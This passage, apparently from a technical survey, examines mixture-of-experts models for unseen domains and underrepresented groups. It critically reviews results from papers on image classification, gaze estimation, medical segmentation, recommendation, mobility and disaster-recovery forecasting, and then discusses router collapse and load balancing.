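Most methods compared with GMoE used ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, so those comparisons can't separate the effect of the experts from that of the newer backbone. Li and colleagues also tested the transformer without experts and a ResNet-50 with stronger pretraining. All four models in the table were trained to minimize the average loss.

| Model | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
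|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.7% | 77.4% | 67.5% | 47.2% | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-50, stronger pretraining | 87.2% | 78.2% | 68.7% | 49.9% | 45.3% | 65.9% |
| Transformer without experts | 86.2% | 79.7% | 72.2% | 42.0% | 47.3% | 65.5% |
| GMoE | 88.1% | 80.2% | 74.2% | 48.5% | 48.7% | 67.9% |

GMoE beat the first ResNet by 4.1 points, with 1.7 points coming from the change of backbone and 2.5 from adding experts (the figures are rounded). More than half of the gain from experts comes from TerraIncognita, where the plain transformer did unusually badly and the better ResNet still beat GMoE. On the other four datasets, experts added 1.5 points on average. The first ResNet was also trained on DomainNet for only a third as long as the transformers, which exaggerates the benefit of changing the backbone.

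Experts gave a similar gain, 2.3 points, when the stopping point was chosen on a second unseen domain. The gain was smaller, 1.1 points, when both models were trained with SWAD, a good training method that averages a network's parameters over part of its training. With SWAD, the plain transformer reached 67.4% and GMoE reached 68.5%.

GMoE has 33.8 million parameters and the plain transformer has 21.7 million. There was no expert-free transformer of GMoE's size, so the comparison still can't separate the effect of the experts from the effect of size. The placement of the experts also mattered more than their presence. Putting them in every second layer lowered the average to 61.1%, which is worse than having no experts.

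Li and colleagues also trained on one DomainNet style at a time and tested on the other five. Average accuracy over the 30 combinations was 22.7% for ResNet-50, 27.9% for the transformer and 28.5% for GMoE, so nearly all the improvement came from changing the backbone from ResNet-50 to the transformer.

### Features that only some domains share

Many methods for unseen domains try to make a network's features "invariant", so that pictures of a given category produce the same distribution of features in every domain. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that this discards features that are useful in only some domains. In their method, MESSI, each expert can learn features that are stable across a subset of the domains. By design, MESSI comes closer than GMoE or MEDRO to specialising by regime, because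 one expert can serve several domains and one domain can use several experts.

Their proof uses an example with four domains and an outcome of +1 or −1. In two of the domains, the first input equals the outcome and the second is noise. In the other two, the roles are reversed. The four domains therefore contain only two regimes, and an expert for each regime would always be right.

The example assumes that the model knows which regime applies. Suppose the noise is also +1 or −1, at random. When the inputs agree, both are correct, but when they disagree, nothing in them shows which is correct. No model can therefore be right more than 75% of the time overall, with or without experts. The sum of the two inputs has the same distribution in all four domains, and a model that uses only this sum already reaches 75%. As with the planners' survey, experts help only if something in the image indicates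 the regime.

MESSI attaches six experts to a pretrained transformer. The router sees only the picture's features, not its domain. During training, the method calculates $\rho_{k,c}^{(m)}$, the average weight that expert m receives on pictures of category c from domain k. It then gives each pair of domains i and j the weight

$$a_{ijc}^{(m)} = \sigma(4\rho_{i,c}^{(m)})\;\sigma(4\rho_{j,c}^{(m)})$$

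where σ is the logistic function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The alignment loss is

$$L_{\text{align}} = \sum_m \sum_c \sum_{i<j} a_{ijc}^{(m)}\; W\!\left(Z_{i,c}^{(m)}, Z_{j,c}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $Z_{i,c}^{(m)}$ is the set of features that expert m produces for category c in domain i. W is an optimal-transport distance, roughly how far one set of features must move to match the other. If an expert handles dogs in both photographs and cartoons, the loss pushes its features for photographed dogs and cartoon dogs together.

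The selection is softer than it sounds. Because σ(0) is ½, an expert that receives no weight on either domain still has a pair weight of 0.25, compared with 0.96 for an expert that receives all of it. The alignment loss doesn't train the router either, since the method treats the pair weights as fixed when it adjusts the parameters. The router learns how to divide the pictures from the classification loss and two penalties:

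$$L_{\text{conf}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_m g_m(x)\log g_m(x)\Big], \qquad L_{\text{bal}} = \sum_m \Big(\mathbb{E}_x[g_m(x)] - \tfrac{1}{6}\Big)^2$$

The first is small when the router concentrates each picture's weight on one expert. The second is a form of load balancing, and is small when all six experts receive equal weight over the whole dataset. A further penalty, $L_{\text{div}}$, discourages the experts from producing similar features. Training minimises

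$$L_{\text{class}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{align}} + 0.02\,(L_{\text{conf}} + L_{\text{bal}} + L_{\text{div}})$$

The next table compares models with transformers of the same size.

| Model | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 86.2% | 72.2% | 42.0% | 47.3% | 61.9% |
| GMoE | 87.3% | 73.5% | 48.2% | 47.8% | 64.2% |
| MESSI, simpler distance | 89.3% | 74.0% | 47.5% | 46.2% | 64.3% |
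| MESSI | 90.9% | 76.1% | 49.3% | 48.6% | 66.2% |

MESSI leads GMoE by two points with 15% fewer parameters. The GMoE scores in this comparison are a little below those that Li and colleagues reported, and MESSI's lead over the reported scores is 1.3 points. MESSI only matched GMoE when it used a measure of distance between features that takes less computation. The full version takes about 12 times as long to train as an ordinary ResNet-50, though the alignment loss adds no computation when the model makes predictions.

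Nguyen and colleagues also tested MESSI on iWildCam, a set of camera-trap pictures of 182 species with 243 training locations. At new locations, its F1 score, averaged over species, was 33.2, against 26.7 for GMoE and 28.0 for a related mixture. MESSI also led by about four points at the locations it had trained on, so part of the gain comes from better recognition overall. They did not compare it with a transformer without experts.

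A third test varied the number of training domains while keeping the number of pictures fixed. The pictures showed handwritten digits at different rotations, with colours that were misleading to different degrees. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that used only shape could score about 75%. MESSI peaked at 75.3% and scored 73.5% with 17 domains. CORAL, which aligns all the domains, peaked at 72.0% and fell to 69.4%, or to 59.8% with the strongest alignment penalty. This supports the claim that aligning too many domains reduces accuracy. But MESSI was compared only with CORAL, so the test doesn't show whether it would beat a model with no alignment.

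### What MESSI's router learned

The most informative comparisons keep the six experts and change the loss. These are the results on PACS:

| Variant | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 89.1% |
| Aligning every pair of domains equally | 87.1% |
| Aligning random pairs | 87.0% |
| Pair weights that ignore category | 88.2% |
| MESSI without the confidence and balance penalties | 89.0% |
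| MESSI without alignment | 86.9% |
| MESSI | 90.9% |

The full method, which uses both alignment and two router penalties, beat the plain mixture by 1.8 points. Alignment without the penalties gave no improvement, and the penalties without alignment made results worse. Equal and random alignment both did worse than no alignment.

Several measurements by Nguyen and colleagues conflict with their explanation that the gain comes from experts serving different subsets of domains. On PACS, the router treated pictures of a given category almost the same way in every training domain, so an expert that handled dogs in photographs also handled them in cartoons and sketches. This might be a sensible division by category, but it doesn't assign different subsets of domains to different experts.

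The router may not have divided the images much. On PACS, the six experts' average weights had a standard deviation of 0.36. Equal use would give zero, and sending every image to one expert would give 0.37 (or 0.41 with the sample formula). One expert therefore had roughly 90% of the weight or more, which is router collapse despite the balance penalty.

A second statistic fits this explanation. To show that MESSI learns a different structure, Nguyen and colleagues correlated its pair weights with those of the model that aligns everything equally, and found a correlation of −0.20 on all four DomainBed datasets. Two six-expert models produce exactly this correlation if each relies on a single expert and those two experts have different numbers. The numbering is arbitrary, so in that case the correlation would not be evidence of a different structure. The models with equal and random alignment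 had a correlation of 1.00, as they would if both relied on the expert with the same number.

Some of the paper's other results are hard to reconcile with a complete collapse. It describes MESSI's routing on PACS as more organised by category than GMoE's. On OfficeHome, it counts 38% of MESSI's experts as practically unused, against 54% of GMoE's, although an expert could count as used with very little weight. The outputs of MESSI's experts there were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.01, compared with 0.92 in GMoE. But the diversity penalty directly encourages different outputs, even from experts that the router rarely uses. MESSI's higher accuracy may well be real without coming from the division of labour that motivated its design.

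The model transferred well even though its features revealed a great deal about which domain a picture came from. In a separate test on PACS, Nguyen and colleagues varied the strength of alignment and checked whether a classifier could identify a picture's training domain from its features and category. At the strength with the best target accuracy, 91.7%, the classifier was right 89.5% of the time. When they increased the strength a thousandfold, the classifier was right only 34.6% of the time, close to chance, but target accuracy fell to 16.1%.

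### Routing faces by appearance

Liu and Lu (2026), in *MoEGaze*, apply experts to people instead of objects. Their model uses a picture of a person's face to estimate where the person is looking, and its error is the angle between the estimated and true directions. They first studied two groups for whom such models often perform poorly, Black people and people who wear glasses. Models trained on one other person from the same group had average errors of about 10 to 12 degrees, compared with 17 to 20 degrees for models trained on a randomly chosen person.

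The benefit was much smaller once a model had learned from many people. Further training on four people with glasses reduced the error for others with glasses from 7.41 to 7.19 degrees, while further training on everybody raised it to 7.64. For Black participants, further training on four Black people reduced the error from 5.97 to 5.76 degrees, and further training on everybody reduced it to 5.84. The 0.08-degree difference between those last two results is weak support for separate experts.

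MoEGaze uses no group labels. A network pretrained on faces encodes each person's appearance, and each of four experts keeps a running average of the faces it has received. The router picks the three experts whose averages are most similar to the new face, and another component combines their outputs. Liu and Lu trained the model on one of two large datasets and tested it on two others.

| Model | Average error over four transfers |
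|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9.21° |
| Swin, a transformer | 7.61° |
| CLIP-Gaze, the best earlier method in the comparison | 6.97° |
| MoEGaze | 6.71° |

Most of MoEGaze's large lead over ResNet-50 seems to come from using several networks, not from choosing between them. On the two transfers where Liu and Lu varied the number of active experts, ResNet-50 had an average error of 8.15 degrees. MoEGaze averaged 6.56 with all four experts active, 6.36 with the best three, and 7.92 with only one. Selecting experts by appearance therefore reduced the error by 0.2 degrees, while using a single expert lost most of the gain over ResNet-50.

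In one transfer test, a smaller version trained on 10% of the pictures also beat an ordinary network trained on all of them. Liu and Lu took that 10% from every participant, so the model still saw the full range of faces. The result shows that the model needs fewer pictures per person, but not whether it can handle a kind of face that is rare in training.

### Rare domains and load balancing

Object detectors often train on several datasets of very different sizes. *DroneDINO*, a detector for ordinary and infrared drone images, reports that this imbalance makes the router overuse the experts for common tasks and underuse the others. To address this, it combines experts that run on every image, experts reserved for one task, and experts that a router chooses freely.

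Load balancing can create the opposite problem. Suppose a model has four experts and one domain supplies 5% of the images. An expert that handled only that domain would have 5% of the load, but the balancing penalty pushes it towards 25%. At 25%, other images would make up four-fifths of its input. The penalty thus discourages the specialist that a minority might need. Global Expert Mapping replaces the learned router because of this harm to rare domains.

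The simplest alternative is to assign experts by dataset. *DAMEX* (2023), designed for a benchmark of 11 varied datasets, trains its router to send each dataset's images to the corresponding expert, while the other layers learn from all the datasets together. This keeps larger datasets from crowding out a small one, but an image from a new dataset has no corresponding expert.

### Averages within a held-out domain

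DomainBed's usual score is an average over pictures and then over domains, which hides large differences between domains. MESSI averaged 48.6% on DomainNet, but scored 69.9% on realistic pictures and 17.8% on quick drawings. Another mixture in the same comparison had a lower average, 45.9%, but scored 28.6% on quick drawings.

Published results on how performance varies within a domain are harder to find. The F1 score on iWildCam gives rare and common species equal weight, but good results on some species can offset failure on others. MEDRO's test on estimating wealth from satellite images is unusual because it includes both an unseen domain and a worst-group score.

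The lack of subgroup results for people is most obvious in MoEGaze. Liu and Lu motivate the model by its potential benefits for Black people and people with glasses, but their main results don't include separate errors for either group.

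## Tests on patients, users and travellers

Unlike MoEGaze, some other mixtures have separate scores for the groups they are meant to help. The information their routers use about a person ranges from a recorded label, such as race, to the person's past choices, and these differences explain many of the results.

### A router that receives the patient's group

In *Distribution-aware Fairness Learning in Medical Image Segmentation From A Control-Theoretic Perspective*, Oh et al. (2025) trained networks to outline structures in medical images (segmentation). Their model, dMoE, has eight experts shared by all patients and a separate router for each group of patients. A label for the patient's race, age band or tumour stage selects the router, so the model doesn't have to discover the groups. The router then sends each patch of the image to two experts. A rare group's router learns only from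 that group's cases, but the experts learn from all patients' cases.

The table gives Dice scores, which are twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect match scores 1. The plain mixture has one router for everybody and doesn't receive the label.

| Image and group | Test cases | Single network | Plain mixture | dMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
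| Rim of the optic nerve, White | 1,532 | 0.811 | 0.817 | 0.825 |
| Rim of the optic nerve, Black | 299 | 0.731 | 0.763 | 0.776 |
| Rim of the optic nerve, Asian | 169 | 0.746 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| Skin lesion, aged 80 or over | 121 | 0.862 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| Skin lesion, aged 60 to 79 | 469 | 0.868 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Skin lesion, under 20 | 24 | 0.875 | 0.882 | 0.880 |
| Prostate, stage T1 | 1 | 0.659 | 0.658 | 0.828 |
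| Prostate, stage T2 | 55 | 0.635 | 0.611 | 0.634 |
| Prostate, stage T3 | 64 | 0.712 | 0.754 | 0.765 |
| Prostate, stage T4 | 12 | 0.609 | 0.682 | 0.767 |

White patients supplied 76% of the training images of eyes, Black patients 15% and Asian patients 9%. On the rim, the gap between White and Black patients was 0.080 with the single network, 0.054 with the plain mixture and 0.049 with dMoE, so most of the improvement came without the race label. Some of the improvement may also come from size rather than routing, because both mixtures have 41% more parameters than the single network. On the optic cup, another structure in the same images, the single network scored 0.850 for White patients and 0.849 for Black patients. dMoE raised both scores, to 0.866 and 0.851, but opened a small gap between the groups.

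Group DRO did no better than the ordinary network on the rim, scoring 0.723 for Black patients. On skin lesions, the age label made almost no difference for the youngest and oldest patients.

Only the prostate test used a different population from the training data. Oh and colleagues trained a network on 721 patients at a hospital in Seoul and tested it on 132 at another in Yongin. The network must outline the region that doctors should irradiate, which tends to be larger for later tumour stages. If the scan doesn't fully reveal the stage, two similar scans may need different outlines, as in a conditional shift.

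The label seems to help here. For stage T4, which made up 6% of the training data, dMoE scored 0.085 more than the plain mixture, which is practically the same size. Three other versions of dMoE, with the experts placed or shared differently, scored between 0.741 and 0.769 for this group. But all these scores come from the same 12 patients, and for the 55 patients at stage T2, dMoE was no better than the single network. A single network given the stage as an ordinary input might have done as well, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

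One patient also determines what the paper's fairness score shows. For an overall Dice score D and group scores $D_g$, it is

$$\frac{D}{1+\sum_g |D-D_g|}$$

dMoE scored 0.546 on this measure, worse than the single network's 0.583. The formula penalises any group that differs from the average, even for the better, and the only T1 patient accounts for more than a third of dMoE's penalty. Leaving that patient out of the sum gives 0.599 for dMoE, 0.598 for the plain mixture and 0.589 for the single network.

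### Users with unusual tastes

Recommender systems predict what someone will like from the choices of similar people, which works poorly for anyone who resembles few others. In *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning*, Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) call this mainstream bias. They scored each user by average similarity to the others, then divided the users into five equal groups, from niche to mainstream.

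The similarity measure divides the number of items both people have chosen by the number that at least one of them has chosen. If one person has rated 20 films and another 200, their similarity can't exceed 0.1, even if the second has rated all 20 of the first person's films. The niche group may therefore include many people with ordinary tastes and short histories. Such people need a model that learns well from little data, whereas people with unusual tastes may need a different rule.

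The model, TALL, has 100 experts. Pan and colleagues argue that an ordinary router, trained mostly on mainstream users, learns to serve them best. They replace it with a formula based on each expert's loss $L_k$ on some of the user's choices that they kept out of the experts' training:

$$g_k = \frac{e^{1/L_k}}{\sum_j e^{1/L_j}}$$

An expert that predicts those choices well gets more weight. This resembles how Nowlan and Hinton used a few recordings to choose an expert for a new speaker.

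TALL also changes how much weight each user gets during training. Mainstream users' recommendations were best after about 60 passes through the data, while niche users' were best after nearly 300. After an initial period of ordinary training, TALL gives more weight to users whose loss has recently been falling. Group DRO would instead give more weight to users whose loss is high.

The table shows results for film ratings from 6,040 users. The score, NDCG, measures how well the top 20 recommendations match choices that the researchers held back. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit to matches near the top.

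| Model | Niche fifth | Most mainstream fifth | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.235 | 0.455 | 0.326 |
| Single model, more weight on niche users | 0.245 | 0.453 | 0.328 |
| Mixture with an ordinary router | 0.251 | 0.455 | 0.323 |
| Mixture with the loss-based router | 0.271 | 0.459 | 0.340 |
| TALL | 0.275 | 0.473 | 0.346 |
| A separate fine-tuned model for each user | 0.271 | 0.466 | 0.342 |

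The ordinary mixture helped niche users more than reweighting did, but lowered the scores of the three middle groups. Every group did better with the loss-based router than with the single model. On average, TALL also slightly outperformed 6,040 separate models.

The router may not be very selective, though. A model that guesses at random among the 3,706 films has a loss of about 8.2 per film, and one that gives the right film a probability of 1 in 400 has a loss of about 6. The formula gives the better model only 5% more weight. Adding up the losses over several films would make the weights even more equal. Unless the code rescales the losses, TALL is close to a plain average of 100 models, and such an average often predicts better than any single model. The paper doesn't include a plain average as a control. The ordinary router also lacked the held-back choices, so the comparison between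 routers partly measures the value of extra data.

Results on two other datasets fit this explanation. TALL improved scores for niche and mainstream users by almost the same proportion, respectively 12.5% and 11.1% on business reviews and 26.5% and 26.1% on CD purchases. The absolute gap between the groups widened on both datasets. All the tests used new choices by users who were already in the training data. This router would have no information to use for a new user with no history.

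### Travellers in three cities

*UniMove* (Han, Ding and colleagues, 2025) predicts where a person will go next. Models of this kind usually give each place its own code, so what they learn in one city can't be used in another. UniMove instead describes each 500-metre square by its mix of shops and services, its coordinates and its popularity, so one transformer can serve several cities. Each layer has four experts, and a router picks two of them at each point of a journey. The router doesn't receive the name of the city, though the descriptions of places may reveal it.

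The subgroups here are cities. Shanghai supplied 86.6% of the recorded journeys, Lhasa 8.6% and Nanchang 4.7%. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was correct for people not in the training data.

| City | Separate model for each city | Joint model without experts | Joint model with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanchang | 26.1% | 32.1% | 33.8% |
| Lhasa | 42.1% | 40.5% | 42.5% |
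| Shanghai | 24.4% | 26.1% | 26.3% |

Nanchang gained 7.7 points from joint training with experts and 6.0 without them, so most of the gain evidently came from sharing data across cities rather than dividing it among experts. The training procedure may have helped too, since it draws each batch of journeys from one randomly chosen city. If it chooses the cities equally often, Nanchang supplies a third of the batches, which is a form of reweighting.

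The results for Lhasa are better evidence that experts help. Without experts, the joint model did worse there than Lhasa's own model, as one would expect if the cities follow conflicting rules. Adding experts more than made up the difference. However, when the router picked only one expert instead of two, the joint model did worse in all three cities than it did without experts, scoring 29.3% in Nanchang.

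Han and colleagues also compared how often each city used each expert. The proportions differed clearly between cities in the first layer but were similar by the last. The researchers conclude that early layers handle differences between cities and later ones capture patterns that cities share. This is plausible, but similar proportions don't prove it, because two cities could each send a quarter of their journeys to every expert and still send different kinds of journey to each. The test also included no new city and no separate scores for groups within a city.

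### Recovery after disasters

*ReMoE* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a model on events that were not in its training data. The model forecasts how quickly movement returns to normal after a disaster. It uses mobile phone data from 5,031 US census tracts (small areas used for population statistics) affected by eight hurricanes, two floods, four winter storms and four wildfires. The model takes 15 days of movement data, ending five days after the disaster, and predicts movement over the following week.

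Five experts each produce a possible recovery curve, and the router blends two of them. The router's 16 inputs describe how far movement fell, how it has recovered so far, and features of the area such as population density and social vulnerability. Another component adjusts the curve using weather and hazard forecasts.

The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points of normal movement. "Learned inputs" means the router used a summary of past movement that the network learned, instead of 11 measures designed by the researchers.

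| Test | Single network instead of experts | Experts, learned inputs | Full ReMoE | Best competing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New areas, known disasters | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| New disaster of a known type | 8.3 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| New type of disaster | 10.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 | 9.1 |

ReMoE's advantage over the single network grew from 0.6 points to 1.8 as the test moved further from the training data, which is consistent with disasters of different types sharing patterns of recovery. On new types of disaster, the designed inputs account for 1.0 of the 1.8 points. Adding experts was not enough by itself, since an ordinary mixture of experts had an error of 8.7 on new disasters of known types and 9.5 on new types, worse than several models without experts.

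The single network is also an imperfect control because it doesn't treat trends and short-term fluctuations separately, as the experts do, and it replaces five experts with one. The data cover only 18 disasters, two of them floods, so the averages over new disaster types rest on very few independent cases.

To interpret the experts, Lyu and colleagues sorted the recovery curves into four types. The router gave one expert 53.7% of the weight for areas with mild disruption and quick recovery, and another expert 51.2% for areas with severe disruption and slow recovery. An even split would give each expert 20%. Hurricanes and floods used overlapping sets of experts in different proportions, so the router seems to sort more by regime than by type of disaster. Part of the match between experts and recovery types is built in, because the 22-day curves used to define the types include all 15 days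 that the router uses.

The paper doesn't report errors by type of recovery or by social vulnerability, although vulnerability is one of the router's inputs. The researchers also excluded tracts with fewer than 50 daily movements to or from other tracts, where the phone data were sparse. So the overall improvement doesn't show whether the model is any more accurate for vulnerable or thinly populated areas.

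### When a better fit does not help with new people

Transport researchers have used mixture models for decades to describe how people choose between cars, buses and trains. These usually fit the data much better than a model with the same coefficients for everybody, but several studies have found that they predict no better. *Model fit vs prediction performance* (Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2026) explains why.

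Suppose half of all travellers take the train 90% of the time and the other half take it 10% of the time. For one trip by a stranger, a mixture that has learned both types predicts a 50% chance of the train, and so does a single model that treats everybody alike. The mixture predicts better over repeated trips by the same traveller. It gives an 82% chance that the traveller makes the same choice twice, while the single model gives 50% because it treats the two trips as independent.

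Researchers usually fit such models to several choices per person, which rewards the mixture for explaining why a person's choices resemble one another. If type r has share $g_r$ and gives choice t the probability $P_r(y_t)$, the two ways of scoring one person's choices are

$$\text{whole sequence: } \sum_r g_r \prod_t P_r(y_t), \qquad \text{one at a time: } \prod_t \sum_r g_r P_r(y_t)$$

Only the one-at-a-time score measures how well the model predicts choices by someone whose past is unknown. Let $LL_{\text{seq}}$ and $LL_{\text{single}}$ be the logarithms of these scores, added up over everybody, and $LL_{\text{fixed}}$ the score of the model with fixed coefficients. The mixture's improvement in fit then splits exactly:

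$$LL_{\text{seq}} - LL_{\text{fixed}} = \underbrace{(LL_{\text{seq}} - LL_{\text{single}})}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{(LL_{\text{single}} - LL_{\text{fixed}})}_{\text{usable for strangers}}$$

Hess and van Cranenburgh measured both parts on 11,022 trips by 373 people, who chose between six ways of travelling. They divided the people into five sets and held out each in turn. For a mixed logit, a mixture in which coefficients vary continuously between people, the improvement was 986 points. Consistency contributed 1,114, so the usable part was −128. They also tested a latent class model with three types of traveller, the same kind of small mixture that Wong and colleagues fitted to evacuees in Florida. Its improvement was 684 points, with 717 from consistency and a usable part of −32 (figures are rounded).

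The usable part can be negative because the mixture can account for repeated choices only through differences in people's tastes. Someone who drives to work usually also drives home, whatever their tastes. The model attributes this pattern to taste, so it exaggerates the differences between people and predicts single trips less well. In simulated data where the mixture's assumptions were true, fitting whole sequences reduced single-trip fit by only 34 points on average, compared with 242 in the corresponding real data. The problem also grew with the number of trips per person. The mixed logit still had a usable gain with ten trips each, but it had a loss with 15.

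The next table gives the average probability each model assigned to the choices people made, for people held out of training. The last column covers only their fourth trip.

| Model | Fitted to sequences | Fitted one choice at a time | Fourth trip, after seeing three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficients | 77.8% | 77.8% | 76.2% |
| Latent class | 76.6% | 78.7% | 79.1% |
| Mixed logit | 73.9% | 78.1% | 81.5% |

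The mixtures predicted trips by travellers they had not been fitted to less well than the simpler model when fitted to sequences of choices, but slightly better when fitted one choice at a time. The second result is more relevant to neural mixtures of experts, because most of them also learn from separate cases. It suggests a real but small benefit, under one point in these data.

A little personal history helped far more. For the mixed logit, using a new person's first trip raised the average probability by 6.2 points, and using the first three raised it by 8.9, from 72.5% to 81.5%. The phone studies in several countries also found that people's own past reports improved predictions more than local data did. Demographic information hardly helped the router. Using sex, age and income to set a person's chances of belonging to each latent class raised the average probability for new people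 only from 76.6% to 76.7%.

A second dataset, in which 2,147 people in the UK chose between hypothetical Covid vaccines, gave a milder version of the same result. With five choices per person in training, the usable part was positive for all seven mixtures but at most 8% of the improvement in fit. The mixtures predicted strangers' choices about as well as the fixed model did.

In the travel data, models also failed on rare kinds of people. When the models used sex, age and income to adjust how much people liked each way of travelling, they assigned a probability below one in a million to the actual choices of a handful of held-out people with unusual combinations of these traits. The average log probability, which is very sensitive to such errors, fell from −0.440 to −0.589 for the fixed model and from −0.450 to −0.903 for the mixed logit. It barely changed, from −0.443 to −0.447, for the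 latent class model that used the same traits only for routing. This is probably because the router can only blend three rules learned from many people, so an unusual person can't push the prediction to an extreme that none of those rules would give. This supports routing even if it doesn't find the right regime, though the evidence comes from very few people in one of the five splits.

### New populations and minority groups

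Most of these tests, including PASM's in Georgia, don't show how well a model works for a minority when it is used in a new place. In the table, only the prostate scans have both a new population and results for rare groups, and those groups total 13 patients.

| Study | Router's information | New population? | Minority results? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues, eyes and skin | Image and recorded group | No | Yes, by race and age | No |
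| Oh and colleagues, prostate | Image and recorded tumour stage | Yes, another hospital | Yes, by stage | Yes |
| Pan and colleagues | The user's own choices | No, the same users | Yes, by similarity to others | No |
| Han and colleagues | Places visited and times | New people, same cities | By city only | No |
| Lyu and colleagues | Early recovery and type of area | Yes, new disasters and types | No | No |
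| Hess and van Cranenburgh | Nothing, demographics or past choices | New people, same surveys | No | No |

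## What routers learn in practice

A mixture can predict well even if its experts don't represent anything in particular. MESSI, for instance, beat its competitors on images although one expert probably did nearly all the predicting. To find out what the experts represent, researchers have to examine the trained model. They record which experts the router picks for which inputs, and switch some experts off to see which predictions get worse.

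### Collapse with known regimes

Pandey (2026), in *More Experts, Worse Dynamics*, trained a four-expert mixture to predict the next value in sequences with three very distinct regimes. Each sequence has 500 steps of a chaotic process, 500 of a steady oscillation and 300 of mostly random noise. Early in training, the router also learned from labels that named the regime. The loss included a load-balancing penalty throughout training.

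The router still sent most steps from all three regimes to the same expert. Over five runs, the mixture's average error was 0.0283, compared with 0.0258 for a single-expert model with a quarter of the capacity. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53), and the mixture had the lower error in two of the five runs. However, its results varied ten times as much as the single-expert model's.

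To check whether bad routing was the cause, Pandey trained another version whose router had the regime labels throughout. The table gives its error in each regime. The collapsed mixture's errors followed a similar pattern.

| Regime | One expert | Four experts, router trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos | 0.0077 | 0.0027 |
| Oscillation | 0.0107 | 0.0176 |
| Noise | 0.0563 | 0.0658 |
| All steps | 0.0200 | 0.0229 |

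With the labels, the mixture improved only on the chaotic stretches, and Pandey found that it did so by smoothing them out, which lost the fine structure of the process. The router still used only two experts for the three regimes, so this wasn't quite a test of perfect routing.

Pandey concludes that collapse was a response to a deeper problem in how this mixture combines its experts. Most mixtures average their experts' predictions, but this one averages their rules for getting from one step to the next. Suppose two experts each describe an oscillation that keeps 99% of its size at every step, but one turns 90 degrees further per step than the other. An equal average of the two rules keeps only 70% at each step, so the oscillation soon dies away. Using one expert for everything avoids this. In a separate comparison, a conventional mixture that averaged predictions had a lower error than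 this one (0.071 against 0.084), though according to Pandey it also did worse than a single expert.

### Load balancing and rare groups

Collapse often has a simpler cause. *Robust Experts* (2025) explains that experts that receive more cases early in training learn faster, so they become more useful and the router picks them even more often. How much collapse hurts accuracy depends on the experts' size. In *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026), two very small experts learned to read handwritten digits. Accuracy fell as the load became more lopsided, and a balancing penalty prevented most of the drop. If each expert were large enough to do the whole task alone, collapse would hardly affect accuracy.

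Teng and colleagues give the usual penalty for N experts as

$$\lambda N \sum_{k} f_k P_k$$

where $f_k$ is the share of cases sent to expert k, $P_k$ is its average routing weight, and λ sets the strength. *LoRA-Mixer* (2025) proves that a closely related penalty has its only minimum where all experts get exactly equal use. Language models have two reasons to want this, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026): it prevents collapse, and it spreads the work evenly over the hardware. The second reason has nothing to do with accuracy, and the model itself may need uneven specialisation.

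Encouraging equal use of experts discourages a specialist for a rare group of people, as it does for a rare image domain. In the planners' example, an expert matched to regime A would handle 90% of households and one matched to regime B would handle 10%. With confident hard routing, the sum multiplied by N is 2(0.9² + 0.1²) = 1.64, compared with 1 under equal use. To reach equal use, the router has to send four in nine regime A households to regime B's expert. If these are typical A households, they outnumber the B households there by four to one, and the expert's best slope moves from −1 to 0.6. Regime B's error is then 2.56, not much better than the 3.24 it gets from a single slope for all households.

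A weak penalty would not go that far. *Input Domain Aware MoE* (2025) explains that the penalty pushes cases across the boundary from a busy expert to an idle one, so in practice the router would also move borderline cases first. More experts help too. With ten, one could serve regime B alone while the other nine shared regime A. But for a group that makes up 1% of the population to have its own expert, the model would need about a hundred experts, too many to train on a survey of 822 people.

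Computing the penalty on small batches can further discourage experts from specialising. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) points out that large language models often compute it separately on small batches that each come from very few domains. If a batch is all computer code, using the experts equally means spreading the code over all of them, so none can specialise in it.

Teng and colleagues also describe a newer method that drops the penalty. After each batch, it raises the router's scores for underused experts and lowers them for overused ones. This avoids a conflict with the main loss, but it still aims for equal use. Tarun, Meister and Bosselut (2026), in *Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases*, adjusted router scores for a different purpose. They trained language models on text that was 86.4% English and only 0.85% Swahili. In a layer with 128 experts, Swahili's proportional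 share would be about one expert. They loosely reserved about four by giving those experts a small bonus in the router's scores whenever the text was Swahili, but the router could still choose others.

Across three model sizes, the bonus lowered the loss on Swahili by 0.3% to 0.6%, while the loss on English rose or fell by less than 0.1%. The gain was small, but the bonus made the model depend much more on particular experts for Swahili. Switching off Swahili's four experts raised the loss on Swahili by 107%. In a model trained without the bonus, switching off the four experts that Swahili used most raised it by only 9%, so ordinary training had not produced a comparable set of Swahili experts.

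Strict separation was less reliable. In a model with eight languages, fixed experts for each language lowered the loss on Khmer by 4.1% but raised it by 1.0% on Swahili, where the bonus lowered it by 0.5%. This resembles Dwork and colleagues' finding that separate classifiers did better when a small group could borrow other groups' data. Strict separation also requires language labels, so the router isn't learning which languages need an expert.

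### Experts and subjects

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined whether the experts in a language model specialize by subject without such a push. They tested three public models: OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which have 64 routed experts in each layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128. They gave the models exam questions in nine domains, such as physics, the humanities, and business and law, and recorded which six or eight experts received the most weight in each domain.

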